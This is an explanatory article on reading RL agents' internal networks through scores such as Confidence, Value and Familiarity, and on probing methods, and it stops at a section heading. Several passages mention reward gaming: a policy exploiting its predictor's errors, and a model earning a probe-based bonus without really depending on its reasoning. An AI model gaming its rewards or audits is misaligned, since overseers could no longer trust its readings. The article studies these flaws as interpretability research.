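# Reading a reinforcement learning agent's own networks for confidence, familiarity and riskiness

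## Reinforcement learning agents and the networks they learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its environment, acts on it, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself so that its later actions bring more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the adjustable parts are neural networks. One network usually chooses the actions, and many agents have at least one more, which estimates future reward or predicts what the environment will do next. Researchers can turn the outputs of these networks into scores with everyday names, such as confidence, familiarity or riskiness, without changing how the agent behaves.

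Researchers are interested in such scores because a trained agent outputs an action at every step and has no output for reporting that a situation is new or that none of its actions fit. A network that steers a robot in four directions has four outputs. If the camera shows a room unlike any in its training, the network still produces four numbers, and the program still picks a direction from them. *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023), a paper from the California research institute SRI International, treats this as a problem of delegation. Someone who hands a task to an agent needs grounds for thinking that it will decide well under current conditions, but nobody can retrieve the reasons for its choices from its model. Tests before deployment give only averages. One of SRI's agents, trained on a battle in the video game StarCraft II, reached its main goal in 36% of 1,000 runs, which is little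 help to an operator who wants to know partway through a run whether that run will succeed.

Averages can also mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes failures in reinforcement learning as often silent. For example, the training curve can climb while performance on the real task gets worse, or a policy can look robust because its developers tested it only on the scenarios they had trained it on.

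### A gridworld with a pit

The parts of an agent are easiest to see in a gridworld, a toy environment made of square cells. This one has six.

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Pit | Goal |

The agent starts in the lower left cell and can move up, down, left or right. If it moves into the outer wall, it stays where it is. Entering the goal gives a reward of +10, entering the pit gives −10, and either one ends the run. Every other move gives 0. The direct route to the goal passes through the pit, so a good agent goes around it by moving up, right, right and down.

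The state is the cell the agent occupies. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) distinguishes the state of the world from what the agent observes. Many agents see only part of their world, but in the grid the observation and the state are the same. The standard model for this simple case is the Markov decision process. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s,a) for taking action a in state s, a probability P(s′|s,a) that state s′ comes next, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

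The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the route round the pit earns 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. One wasted step would reduce that to 6.56.

A policy, π(a|s), is the function that turns a state into an action or into probabilities over the actions. The value function V(s) is the return to expect, on average, from starting in state s and following the policy from there:

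V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, then follow π]

The E stands for the average over all chance outcomes. For the policy that goes round the pit, V is 10 in cell C, 9 in B, 8.1 in A and 7.29 at the start. These values depend on the policy as well as the cell. An agent that sometimes moved down from B by mistake would have a lower V in B and in the cells that lead to it. The numbers given here are the true values, whereas a real agent has learned estimates of them, which can be wrong.

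The Q-function does the same job for single actions. Q(s,a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy it satisfies a recursive equation:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) · max Q(s′,b)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions b available there. In cell B, moving right has a Q of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Moving up hits the wall and wastes a step, so it is worth 8.1. Moving left is worth 7.29, and moving down is worth −10. The largest of the four equals V(B), because an agent that always takes its best action has V(s) = max Q(s,a).

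An agent starts without any of these numbers and has to build them up from experience. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule by which Q-learning, a classic algorithm, revises its estimate after each move:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a))

The learning rate α sets how far each new experience shifts the old estimate. Suppose α is 0.5 and every entry begins at 0. The first time the agent steps down from C into the goal, Q(C, down) rises to 5. If it repeats the route on the next run, moving right from B leads to C, whose best action is now worth 5, so Q(B, right) rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. Value spreads backwards from the goal, one cell per run. The 2.25 doesn't show where it came from. This is one reason why, as Sequeira and Gervasio put it in 2020, the "why" behind an agent's decisions gets lost during learning.

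The grid needs a table of only sixteen numbers, one for each of the four actions in each of the four cells where the agent can still move. An agent that plays from video images cannot keep such a table, since almost every image is new to it, so a network computes the numbers from the image. In a table, the entry for a state the agent has never visited still holds its starting value, and a count of visits to that state would be zero. A network generalises from the states it trained on, and its output for an unvisited state looks like any other output.

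### What each family of algorithm leaves to be read

Algorithms differ in which of these functions they learn, and we can read from an agent only the quantities it has learned to compute. Murphy gives separate chapters to value-based, policy-based and model-based methods. Sequeira and Gervasio add distributional methods as a fourth family for reading agents.

Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the policy network directly, so that actions which led to high returns become more probable. The trained network gives a probability for each action in each state. In cell B, a well-trained agent might give 0.97 to moving right and 0.01 to each of the other three moves. Many of these algorithms are actor-critic methods, which also train a second network, the critic, to estimate V(s). Together the two networks show which action the agent favours and how much return it expects from the current state, but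 not how bad the rejected actions would be. Bumping into the wall loses only a single step, while stepping into the pit loses everything, yet both have a probability of 0.01.

Value-based algorithms learn Q(s,a), which shows that difference clearly, with 8.1 for the wall and −10 for the pit. The best-known deep version is the Deep Q-Network, which replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network. Such an agent normally picks the action with the largest Q. It doesn't output action probabilities, so anyone who wants them has to derive them from the Q-values with a formula.

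A Q-value is an average, so it doesn't show how much the possible returns vary. Suppose the floor of cell B is wet, and one in ten attempts to move right ends in the pit. The return is then 9 in 90% of attempts and −10 in the other 10%. The mean is 7.1, a return that never occurs. Distributional algorithms learn the whole spread of possible returns. A common design fixes a list of possible returns and has the network assign a probability to each. SRI's agent for the Atari game Breakout used 51 of them, between −10 and 10. In the wet cell, a good distributional agent would show two separate peaks, a large one at 9 and a small one at −10.

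Real agents may not learn these shapes correctly. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) compared the return distributions of such agents, state by state, with distributions grounded in the environment itself. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, between 40% and 95% of the strongest risk trade-offs implied by the learned distributions were provably false, and the audit could confirm almost none. The same audit did recover the real risks in control environments with trade-offs of known size, so the method does not seem to be at fault. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to read risk from this family, which in theory offers the most information about it.

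Model-based algorithms learn a predictor of the environment, which takes a state and an action and outputs the next state and the reward. The agent can then practise on predicted steps in place of real ones, so it needs less real experience. However, a policy can learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, scoring well in situations that the real environment would never produce. Developers therefore often train an ensemble of several predictors, each learning separately from a different random sample of the same experience, so that no single predictor's errors dominate. Developers use the ensemble to improve training, but an observer can also measure how far its predictors disagree.

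One agent can belong to several families. SRI's simulated hopping robot learned an ensemble of predictors that each output a distribution, and a policy trained on their predictions. It was the only one of the three agents in Sequeira and Gervasio's experiments that allowed every kind of reading they had defined.

### Entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

Several of these outputs are probability distributions, and entropy is the usual measure of how evenly a distribution spreads over its options. For n options with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the normalised form is

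J = −(1 / log n) · Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Dividing by log n keeps J between 0 and 1 however many options there are. J is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when every option is equally likely. The policy that gives 0.97 to moving right in cell B has a J of about 0.12. A policy that split its probability evenly between two of the four moves would have a J of 0.5. The SRI researchers took this form from ecology, where E. C. Pielou used it in 1966 to describe the diversity of biological collections.

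Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, but not why. An untrained agent may choose evenly between two routes because it has learned nothing about either, while a well-trained agent may do so because it has learned that both are equally good.

Uncertainty can be divided into two kinds with different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment. Sequeira and Gervasio describe it as the unknowns that differ each time someone runs the same experiment. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of experience. Crossing the wet cell involves both. An agent that has crossed it twice without slipping has almost no evidence about how slippery it is, and might well put the chance of a fall near zero. After ten thousand crossings, it has a good estimate of that chance, one in ten, and little epistemic uncertainty remains. The aleatoric uncertainty is just as large as before,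 because practice can't reveal whether the next crossing will end in the pit.

A supervisor can address epistemic uncertainty by training the agent more, and aleatoric uncertainty by choosing a different route or drying the floor. It is natural to look for aleatoric uncertainty in a learned distribution over outcomes, and for epistemic uncertainty in disagreement among the predictors in an ensemble. If someone opened a door in the wall of the grid after training, the predictions about the room behind it would tend to scatter, because the predictors would have no shared experience of that room to make them agree.

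### Where the approach came from

The institutional push came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships*, its announcement of 31 January 2019, launched the Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme to develop learning systems that continuously assess their own performance and report it to the people working with them. The programme manager, Jiangying Zhou, illustrated the idea with a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car can tell a person from an object with 90% accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times, while the other is 99% accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times. The passenger needs both numbers for each car, because the second shows how much experience the accuracy figure is based on.

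In September and October 2019 DARPA awarded four CAML contracts worth a total of $20.9 million, including $4.7 million for SRI, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*. The plan was for three years of research and a year of demonstrations, and DARPA's *CAML* page now lists the programme as complete. Other teams pursued the same goal with different methods. Charles River Analytics' *Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths* describes gridworld agents that kept well clear of obstacles after training on slippery ground and took the shortest path after training on normal ground. The team then recovered the agents' strategies from their observed behaviour, without looking inside the networks.

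SRI's framework slightly predates its contract. Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio (2019) presented a first version at a workshop in March of that year, in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection*. They proposed searching an agent's record of interaction for "interestingness elements", or situations that might be worth a person's attention, using mostly data that standard algorithms already collect. The 2020 journal version tested the idea on the arcade game Frogger. The agents saw only what lay in the four directions around the frog, with six possible contents for each direction, which makes at most 1,296 states. That was few enough for the program to identify rarely visited states by counting the agent's visits to each one. It also recorded which actions the agent had taken in each state and what had followed.

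Counting visits doesn't work when the observation is an image, because the agent rarely sees the same one twice. The StarCraft II agent, for example, saw a map of 192 by 144 positions with several layers of information at each, and would almost never see exactly the same map again. Sequeira and Gervasio anticipated this problem in 2020. They expected some elements to carry over directly, since a policy network already outputs the probabilities needed to compute how settled its choice is, but they expected to need a separate model to replace the visit counts. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) extended the approach to deep networks. It computes five scores, or dimensions, from an actor-critic agent's policy and value networks: Value, Confidence, Goal Conduciveness, Incongruity and Riskiness.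 The 2023 paper added Stochasticity and Familiarity, which draw on distributional and model-based agents. Both papers acknowledge DARPA's support.

DARPA wanted machines that could communicate how likely they were to succeed under specific conditions. The SRI researchers chose instead to characterise an agent through its own internal signals, not its performance on external measures. Competence in the ordinary sense is how reliably an agent achieves the intended task under stated conditions. An observer measures it from outside, and an agent's internal signals can indicate confidence even when the agent is failing the task. Suppose the designer of the gridworld had mistyped the sign of the pit's reward, making it +10. A well-trained agent would step straight from the start into the pit, with a high estimated value and an entropy near zero. Both numbers would be accurate descriptions of the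 agent, but it would fail the intended task on every run.

### Its place among ways of explaining agents

Saulières reviews more than 250 papers on explainable reinforcement learning and sorts them first by whether they try to explain an agent's whole policy, a particular sequence of its behaviour, or a single action. Among the papers on whole policies, the largest group, with 88 works, makes the policy itself readable. Some of these train an agent whose policy is a set of rules or an equation from the start. Others train a readable substitute, most often a decision tree, to imitate an existing network. A person can use the tree to look up what the agent would probably do in a given state. The tree does little to solve the problem of the unfamiliar room because, like the network it imitates, it outputs an action for every state.

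Saulières places SRI's papers of 2020 and 2023 among 29 works that summarise policies, chiefly because they select sequences of behaviour for people to look at. The 2023 paper appears there a second time for its use of SHAP, a technique that divides a model's output among the input features responsible for it. However, the methods most similar to SRI's scores are in a category of two entries that Saulières calls inspection, which covers work that tracks an agent's metrics, such as the probability of its actions and its confidence in them, and plots the results.

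## How an agent is read without changing it

A probe is any procedure that takes signals from an agent's networks without changing the agent's policy. A reading is the number a probe produces at one time step. Probes differ in how much extra training they need, and the more a probe has to learn, the harder it is to tell whether a reading reflects the agent or the probe.

The simplest probes compute a statistic from the agent's existing outputs. One example is the entropy of the action probabilities in cell B of the gridworld, which is about 0.12. Such a probe needs no training, so it can mislead only if the agent's outputs are wrong or the formula doesn't measure what its name suggests.

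If the agent doesn't produce the quantity an engineer wants, the engineer can train a side model on recordings of the agent's experience. A side model is a separate network used only to produce readings. The engineer might train several to predict the next observation and treat their disagreement as a sign of an unfamiliar situation, or train one to predict whether the run will succeed. A side model makes its own mistakes, and it learns only from the runs the engineer recorded. Those runs may not cover everything the agent encountered in training, so a situation can be new to the side model even though the agent has seen it before.

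Other probes read a network's hidden activations, the layers of intermediate numbers it computes between its input and its output. These activations may hold information that never reaches the output, and researchers can train a small predictor to recover it. Much of the literature uses the word "probe" only for such predictors. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), for example, defines a probe as an auxiliary model that researchers train after the main system is finished and frozen, and that does not affect how the system behaves.

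### SRI's procedure

SRI's framework, IxDRL, computes statistics from outputs the agent's networks already produce. After training ends and the networks' weights are fixed, engineers run the agent many times from varied starting conditions. At every step, a program records the observation, the chosen action, the reward and the networks' outputs, such as the value of the state and the probability of each action. The record of one run is called a trace. The program then converts the recorded outputs into one score per dimension for each step, from −1 to 1. Analysts look for patterns in these scores, for instance by grouping traces with similar scores.

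Confidence, for example, is calculated as 1 − 2J, where J is the normalised entropy of the action probabilities. The policy that gives a probability of 0.97 to moving right in cell B has a Confidence of about 0.76. An even split between two of the four moves gives 0, and an even split between all four gives −1. Sequeira and Gervasio describe every score as an amount of competence along its dimension. This suits Confidence better than Riskiness, since a high Riskiness score mostly reflects the agent's situation.

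The formulas use only data from the current and earlier steps. Sequeira and colleagues imposed this limit so that the scores could be computed while the agent runs. Scaling Value still requires the finished recordings, however, because it uses the lowest and highest estimates in all the traces. An operator who wanted live scores would have to set that scale beforehand from earlier runs.

### The three test agents

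Sequeira and Gervasio tried the procedure on three agents and recorded 1,000 traces of each. They deliberately set up the training so that the agents would fall short of optimal play and have some weaknesses that the scores could reveal.

The first agent plays Breakout, the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. It receives the last four frames as small greyscale images and chooses among four actions. It trained for two million steps with distributional Q-learning. A trace ends when the agent loses a life, and the mean score per trace was 110 ± 143. The spread is larger than the mean because the agent lost its life early in many traces and cleared most of the wall in others. It often failed to clear the last few bricks and bounced the ball through empty space in an endless loop.

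Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. Its agent receives 11 numbers for the positions and speeds of the body parts, and sets the turning force on three joints. It trained for 150,000 steps with Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which uses a second algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), to train the policy. The agent was the most reliable of the three, with a mean score of 3,415 ± 105.

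The StarCraft II agent commands a small force that starts at the bottom of a map and has to destroy a command centre at the top. Enemy troops guard buildings in the two side lanes. If the agent defeats the guards, it usually receives reinforcements. The best are Banshees, aircraft that can fly over obstacles and that the command centre's defenders cannot shoot down. The agent gives one order at a time to each of four types of unit. It trained with an actor-critic algorithm on a reward that combined five things, including the capture of the command centre, units gained and lost, and a small penalty for each step. It won 36% of runs, lost its whole force in 25% and ran out of time in 39%.

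| | Breakout | Hopper | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Distributional Q-learning | MBPO with SAC | Actor-critic |
| Result over 1,000 traces | 110 ± 143 | 3,415 ± 105 | 36% won, 25% lost, 39% timed out |
| Value, Goal Conduciveness, Incongruity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence, Riskiness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stochasticity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Familiarity | No | Yes | No |
| Scores at each step | 6 | 10 | 13 |

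The table has gaps because the agents had not all learned to compute the same things. The StarCraft agent had not learned the distribution over outcomes that Stochasticity requires, and only the Hopper agent had the ensemble of predictors that Familiarity requires. An engineer could train a separate ensemble for the other two agents, but SRI did not do so in these experiments.

An agent can have more scores than dimensions because some agents make several choices at once. Hopper has a Confidence score for each of its three joints and another for their average, so its seven dimensions give ten scores. The StarCraft agent has a Confidence score and a Riskiness score for each of its four unit types, plus an average for Confidence and another for Riskiness, so its five dimensions give thirteen scores.

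### How far the policy stays unchanged

Computing an SRI score cannot alter any action, because the program works from a copy of the outputs. The same observation still leads to the same action probabilities. To compare an agent before and after adding a probe, an engineer must also hold constant the rule that turns outputs into actions.

*Prism* (2026) describes a Go-playing agent whose decisions must pass through a built-in set of discrete concepts. Unlike a probe, these concepts are part of the policy. When the researchers replaced the agent's concept with another, its move changed in 69.4% of 2,500 trials, which shows that the concepts affect its play. One version of the agent also appeared to play better with the concepts than without them, but probably because the version without them still made occasional random moves during testing, as it had in training.

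Computing the scores does not change the policy, but SRI expects operators to respond to them by guiding the agent, training it further or forbidding certain actions in certain conditions. Suppose a supervisor takes over whenever the gridworld agent reaches the wet cell, where one crossing in ten ends in the pit, and always gets it across safely. Runs from that cell now return 9, but the agent's value estimate is still 7.1, which is correct for the agent alone but too low for the agent with the supervisor. The new traces also contain no falls, so a side model trained on them would learn that the cell is safe.

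Developers change the policy if they include a reading in the training reward. An agent rewarded for Confidence could raise its probability of moving right in cell B from 0.97 to 0.999. Its Confidence would rise from 0.76 to 0.99, although it had learned nothing new about the grid. Hopper's training already has the opposite effect, because SAC rewards entropy to keep the agent exploring, which tends to lower its Confidence.

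In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a language model that follows a group conversation and decides when to speak or stay silent. They wanted its written reasoning to reflect how it really decides. To avoid this problem, they kept their probes out of the reward so that they wouldn't train the model against its own audit. In one experiment they instead gave a 30% bonus for correct decisions that changed when they cut the reasoning short. The bonus didn't make decisions depend more on the reasoning. They also found that the measure behind it was flawed, because replacing the removed text with neutral filler changed more decisions than removing it alone. A model could therefore have earned the bonus by depending on the presence of some text, whatever the text said.

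### Linear probes and control tasks

The usual tool for hidden activations is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If a question has several possible answers, the probe has one set of weights for each answer k and picks the answer with the largest total:

score of answer k = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations and w₁ to wₙ are the weights for answer k. Researchers keep the probe this simple to limit how much it can compute on its own.

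In the gridworld, the start and cell B are one move from the pit, and cells A and C are not. If the network receives the column and row of the agent's cell as input, a linear probe on those two numbers can't classify all four cells correctly. B lies exactly halfway between A and C, so a weighted sum that is low for both of them must be low for B too. If a linear probe on the hidden activations succeeds, the network appears to have computed where the danger is.

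However, a large hidden layer can make a linear probe's task too easy. With 128 activations and only four cells, the probe can usually learn any labelling of the cells, even a random one, so its success would show only that the activations differ from cell to cell.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang devised a test for this problem. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, a language model, to identify each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

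A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A larger probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could have reached that accuracy largely by memorising. Of the two ELMo layers compared, the first gave slightly higher accuracy and the second gave higher selectivity, so accuracy alone doesn't settle which layer represents parts of speech better.

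### Information that is present and information that the policy uses

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the activations carry some information, which the network may not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained networks on language tasks and found that probes recovered a property of the sentence about equally well whether or not the task required that property.

Researchers test whether a policy uses a piece of information by editing the activations and watching what the agent does. This deliberately changes the agent's behaviour, so it is a way to test what a probe has found rather than a kind of probe. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used this method to investigate whether an agent with no explicit model of its environment planned ahead. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player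 pushes four boxes onto four targets.

For each square of the board, one linear probe was trained to predict from which direction the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and another to predict where the agent would push a box from it. The correct answers came from recordings of the rest of each run. Each probe used only the square's 32 activations and, with five possible answers, had 160 weights. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the raw board, which suggests that the network, rather than the probes, had computed a route.

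Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never steps here" to the activations for squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for stepping that way. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with 28% to 34% for random edits of similar size. Redirecting a box was harder, with success rates of 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits. Both results indicate that the agent acts on the route that the probes decode.

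Many studies delete information instead of adding it, and the results are easy to misread. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives the example of a network that stores the same fact in two places. A researcher trains a probe to read the first copy, then deletes that copy. Performance collapses if the network relies on the deleted copy and stays the same if it relies on the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs the fact, because the second copy is still there.

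Jiang found the same problem in small sequence models trained on tasks such as counting brackets. After he deleted the direction that a probe had found, a new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case he checked. He then removed one direction after another until no linear probe did better than chance. This lowered the task accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 3%. The models therefore needed information that had looked unnecessary when he deleted only one direction.

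A network can even compute the right answer, use it and still do something else. Chess networks provide good examples. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes a 2022 study by McGrath and colleagues as one of the first to probe them. That study tracked where and when AlphaZero came to represent concepts such as having both bishops.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. They passed the activations of intermediate layers through the network's own policy output, which shows the move each layer favours without a trained probe. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final layer chose another. In these puzzles, probes could still decode a later move of the winning line with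 up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Interrupting the flow of that information made the correct move less likely, so the network was using it, but not enough to change the final choice.

These puzzles also matter for SRI's kind of reading, because Leela's policy and value outputs disagreed on them. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the policy's move. An observer who read only the policy output would have had no sign that the network already contained a better answer. Sandmann and colleagues traced most of the errors to a preference for safe moves in the late layers. When they pushed the activations against that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

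### Testing probes where the truth is known

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, used tasks simple enough to write down everything an agent should keep track of, which nobody can do for chess or StarCraft. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a handful of states that moves from one to another as symbols arrive. In the parity task, the state is "even" or "odd", and every 1 flips it. The agent receives all the symbols but never the state. It chooses the symbol on about half of the steps, and the rest are random. It earns a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state, such as "even". The agent could work out the state from the symbols, and Allchin asked whether the reward teaches it to do so.

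Allchin calculated the best possible success rate for each task and expressed the agent's result as a fraction of it. He then trained a linear probe to identify the true state from the agent's activations. To allow for states that occur more often than others, he used a recovery score:

recovery = (acc − maj) / (1 − maj)

Here acc is the probe's accuracy, and maj is the accuracy of always naming the most common state. If the machine spends 60% of its time in one state and the probe is right 90% of the time, recovery is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Allchin also trained the same kind of network directly on the correct states. It learned them almost perfectly, so limited network capacity does not explain the cases where a probe failed on an agent.

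The probe's result can also depend on which states the agent visits. An agent may keep the machine in a few states, which makes the state easier to guess. Allchin therefore tested the probes both on the agent's own runs and on runs with random symbols. In one task with a five-state counter, recovery fell from 0.48 to 0.26 on the random runs. Of 153 newly generated automata, ten passed the test on the agent's own runs but failed it on random ones. A probe tested only in usual situations may therefore be unreliable in unusual ones.

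The probes revealed differences that reward alone could not. In one task, the agent reached only 41% of the best possible success rate, although the probe read the state well. Allchin calls this a planning gap, in which the agent needs to make better use of what it represents. In another task, which he extracted from code that checks product barcodes, the agent also did badly, but the probe did hardly better than always naming the most common state. He calls this a perception gap, in which the agent still needs to learn the state.

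Perception gaps were especially common in permutation automata, in which no symbol leads two different states to the same one. An agent that loses track of the state in such a task cannot recover it from recent symbols, so it has to track every symbol from the beginning. The state probe failed in 86 of 103 permutation automata and in 20 of 50 others. The agent reached at least 85% of the optimal success rate in only two of these 106 cases, so agents rarely did well in these tasks without representing the state.

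Allchin also edited the activations to represent a different state and checked whether the agent switched to the action that suited that state. Seven agents given extra training to predict the state or upcoming observations switched in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% after random edits of the same size. Agents trained on reward alone were less consistent. In a task where the state was readable but the agents played poorly, the rate ranged from 4% to 47% across five training runs, and in two of the five the edits worked no better than random ones. Those two agents may have ignored the state or read it from another part of the activations, as in Jiang's example of the two copies.

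### Ruling out what the input already gives away

A probe can also succeed because the answer is partly obvious from the input. Mendi and Bent faced this problem when testing whether the language model Qwen3-8B had already decided to speak before it wrote out its reasoning. Speaking is the right choice in about 13% of cases, so a probe that always predicts silence would be right about 87% of the time. They therefore used AUROC, which measures how often a probe ranks a random "speak" case above a random "silent" one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

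Before the reasoning began, the probe scored 0.664, and a simple classifier that had only the words of the conversation scored 0.631. The difference is small compared with the variation between tests, so most of the apparent early decision was information available in the text. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976. The method can detect an early decision where one exists. On a version of the model trained to answer directly, the probe scored 0.997 before any output, compared with 0.621 for the text alone.

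Many of Mendi and Bent's "silent" examples came from a different source than the "speak" examples, so a probe could have learned to recognise the source. To control for this, they compared cases within the same type of conversation. They also trained probes on shuffled labels to measure chance performance, and chose which layer to read without looking at the test data. Probes trained on short excerpts still did little better than chance on full conversations. New probes trained on full conversations found a modest early signal beyond what the text provided, so the conclusion that the model decides late is best supported for the short excerpts. The high score after the reasoning is also ambiguous, because the model has written its explanation by then and the probe may only be detecting what it wrote.

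The same comparison would be useful for scores that need no trained probe. Sequeira and Gervasio report that the StarCraft agent gives a high value to a situation only when it has Banshees. An operator could get much of the same information by checking the map for these aircraft, so the Value score is useful only for what it adds to that check.

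## Value, its change over time, and its errors

Three of SRI's seven dimensions come from one network output, V(s), the estimated return from the current state. Value is this estimate on a scale from −1 to 1. Goal Conduciveness measures how fast the estimate is rising or falling, and Incongruity measures how much better or worse each step turns out than the previous estimate implied. An error in V(s) can therefore distort all three.

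### The formulas and a worked trace

To compute Value, the program finds the lowest and highest estimates in all the recorded traces and places every other estimate between them:

v(t) = (V(sₜ) − lowest V) / (highest V − lowest V)

Value(t) = 2v(t) − 1

Sequeira and Gervasio propose it as a way to find situations in which the agent is close to its goals or far from them.

Goal Conduciveness uses the slope of v, its change per step, which the program estimates from the three latest values:

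slope(t) = (3v(t) − 4v(t−1) + v(t−2)) / 2

Goal Conduciveness(t) = sin(arctan(100 × slope(t)))

The sine of the arctangent of any number x is x/√(1 + x²), which always lies between −1 and 1. A negative score should indicate to an operator that the agent is moving away from its goal, and a sudden, large negative score may indicate an unexpected outside event.

Incongruity uses the temporal-difference error. If V is right, the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state equals, on average, the value of the current state. The temporal-difference error is the amount by which a single step departs from this:

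δ(t) = rₜ + γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

Incongruity(t) = δ(t) / (highest reward − lowest reward)

A positive error means the step turned out better than estimated. The bracketed term in the Q-learning rule is the same kind of error.

In the gridworld with the wet floor in cell B, with γ = 0.9, the true V is 10 in C, 7.1 in B, 6.39 in A and 5.75 at the start. Suppose the agent moves up, bumps into the wall once in A, and then crosses B safely. Rewards range from −10 to 10, so the divisor for Incongruity is 20.

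| Step | Cell | V | Value | Goal Conduciveness | Incongruity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | 5.75 | −1.00 | – | – |
| 2 | A | 6.39 | −0.70 | – | 0 |
| 3 | A (after the bump) | 6.39 | −0.70 | −0.99 | −0.032 |
| 4 | B | 7.10 | −0.37 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | C | 10.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.095 |

At step 5, the agent has crossed the wet cell without falling. V(B) included the risk of a fall, so the safe crossing is a pleasant surprise of 0.9 × 10 − 7.1 = 1.9, or 0.095 after scaling. The bump at step 3 loses the agent a tenth of 6.39, so Incongruity is slightly negative.

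Goal Conduciveness at step 3 is close to its minimum, although V has not fallen. The slope formula in effect fits a curve through the last three values of V, and when those values rise and then level off, the curve slopes down at its end. The difference between the last two values would have given 0. An operator who treats negative scores as alarms would get a false alarm whenever steady progress pauses.

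The two scores also overlap. The temporal-difference error equals the reward plus the change in V, minus (1 − γ)V(sₜ). When γ is close to 1 and the step brings no reward, Incongruity is almost the same as the one-step change in V, which Goal Conduciveness also measures.

### How scaling shapes the scores

The factor of 100 makes Goal Conduciveness sensitive to small slopes. A slope of 0.001 gives a score of 0.10, a slope of 0.01 gives 0.71, and a slope of 0.05 gives 0.98. In the small grid, almost any move pushes the score to its limit. The factor suits longer tasks better. StarCraft II traces last 160 steps on average, and a steady climb from the bottom of the scale to the top over that time would give 0.53. The factor also magnifies noise. Independent errors of only 0.4% of the range in the three estimates typically shift the slope by about 0.01.

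Min-max scaling makes Value relative to the sample. The start has a value of 7.29 on a dry floor and 5.75 on a wet one, but it scores −1 in both cases because its value is the lowest in each set of traces. An agent whose estimates all lay between 0.1 and 0.2 would also have scores from −1 to 1. Value can therefore be used to rank one agent's situations, but not to determine which of two agents expects more reward.

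Sequeira and Gervasio nevertheless compare their agents in this way. They report that the Hopper agent's mean Value was above 0.5 and the other two agents' means were negative, and they say this is expected because Hopper performs best. Hopper does perform best, but its mean Value is weak evidence of that, because it only shows that Hopper's estimates mostly lie near the top of their own range. A few unusually low estimates would be enough to cause this.

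A single extreme estimate can change every other score. If the network once gave a state in the wet grid a value of 50, the score of cell C would fall from 1 to −0.81, and all the other cells would score even lower. Slopes would shrink to about a tenth of their size. Goal Conduciveness uses the same scaled values, so in live use it needs a preset scale, as Value does.

One way to set that scale is to rescale the returns in the data to between −1 and 1 before training the value network, as *WCM* (Fei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does with robot data. The limits then come from returns that robots actually received and are available before the robot starts work.

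### Value in the StarCraft II runs

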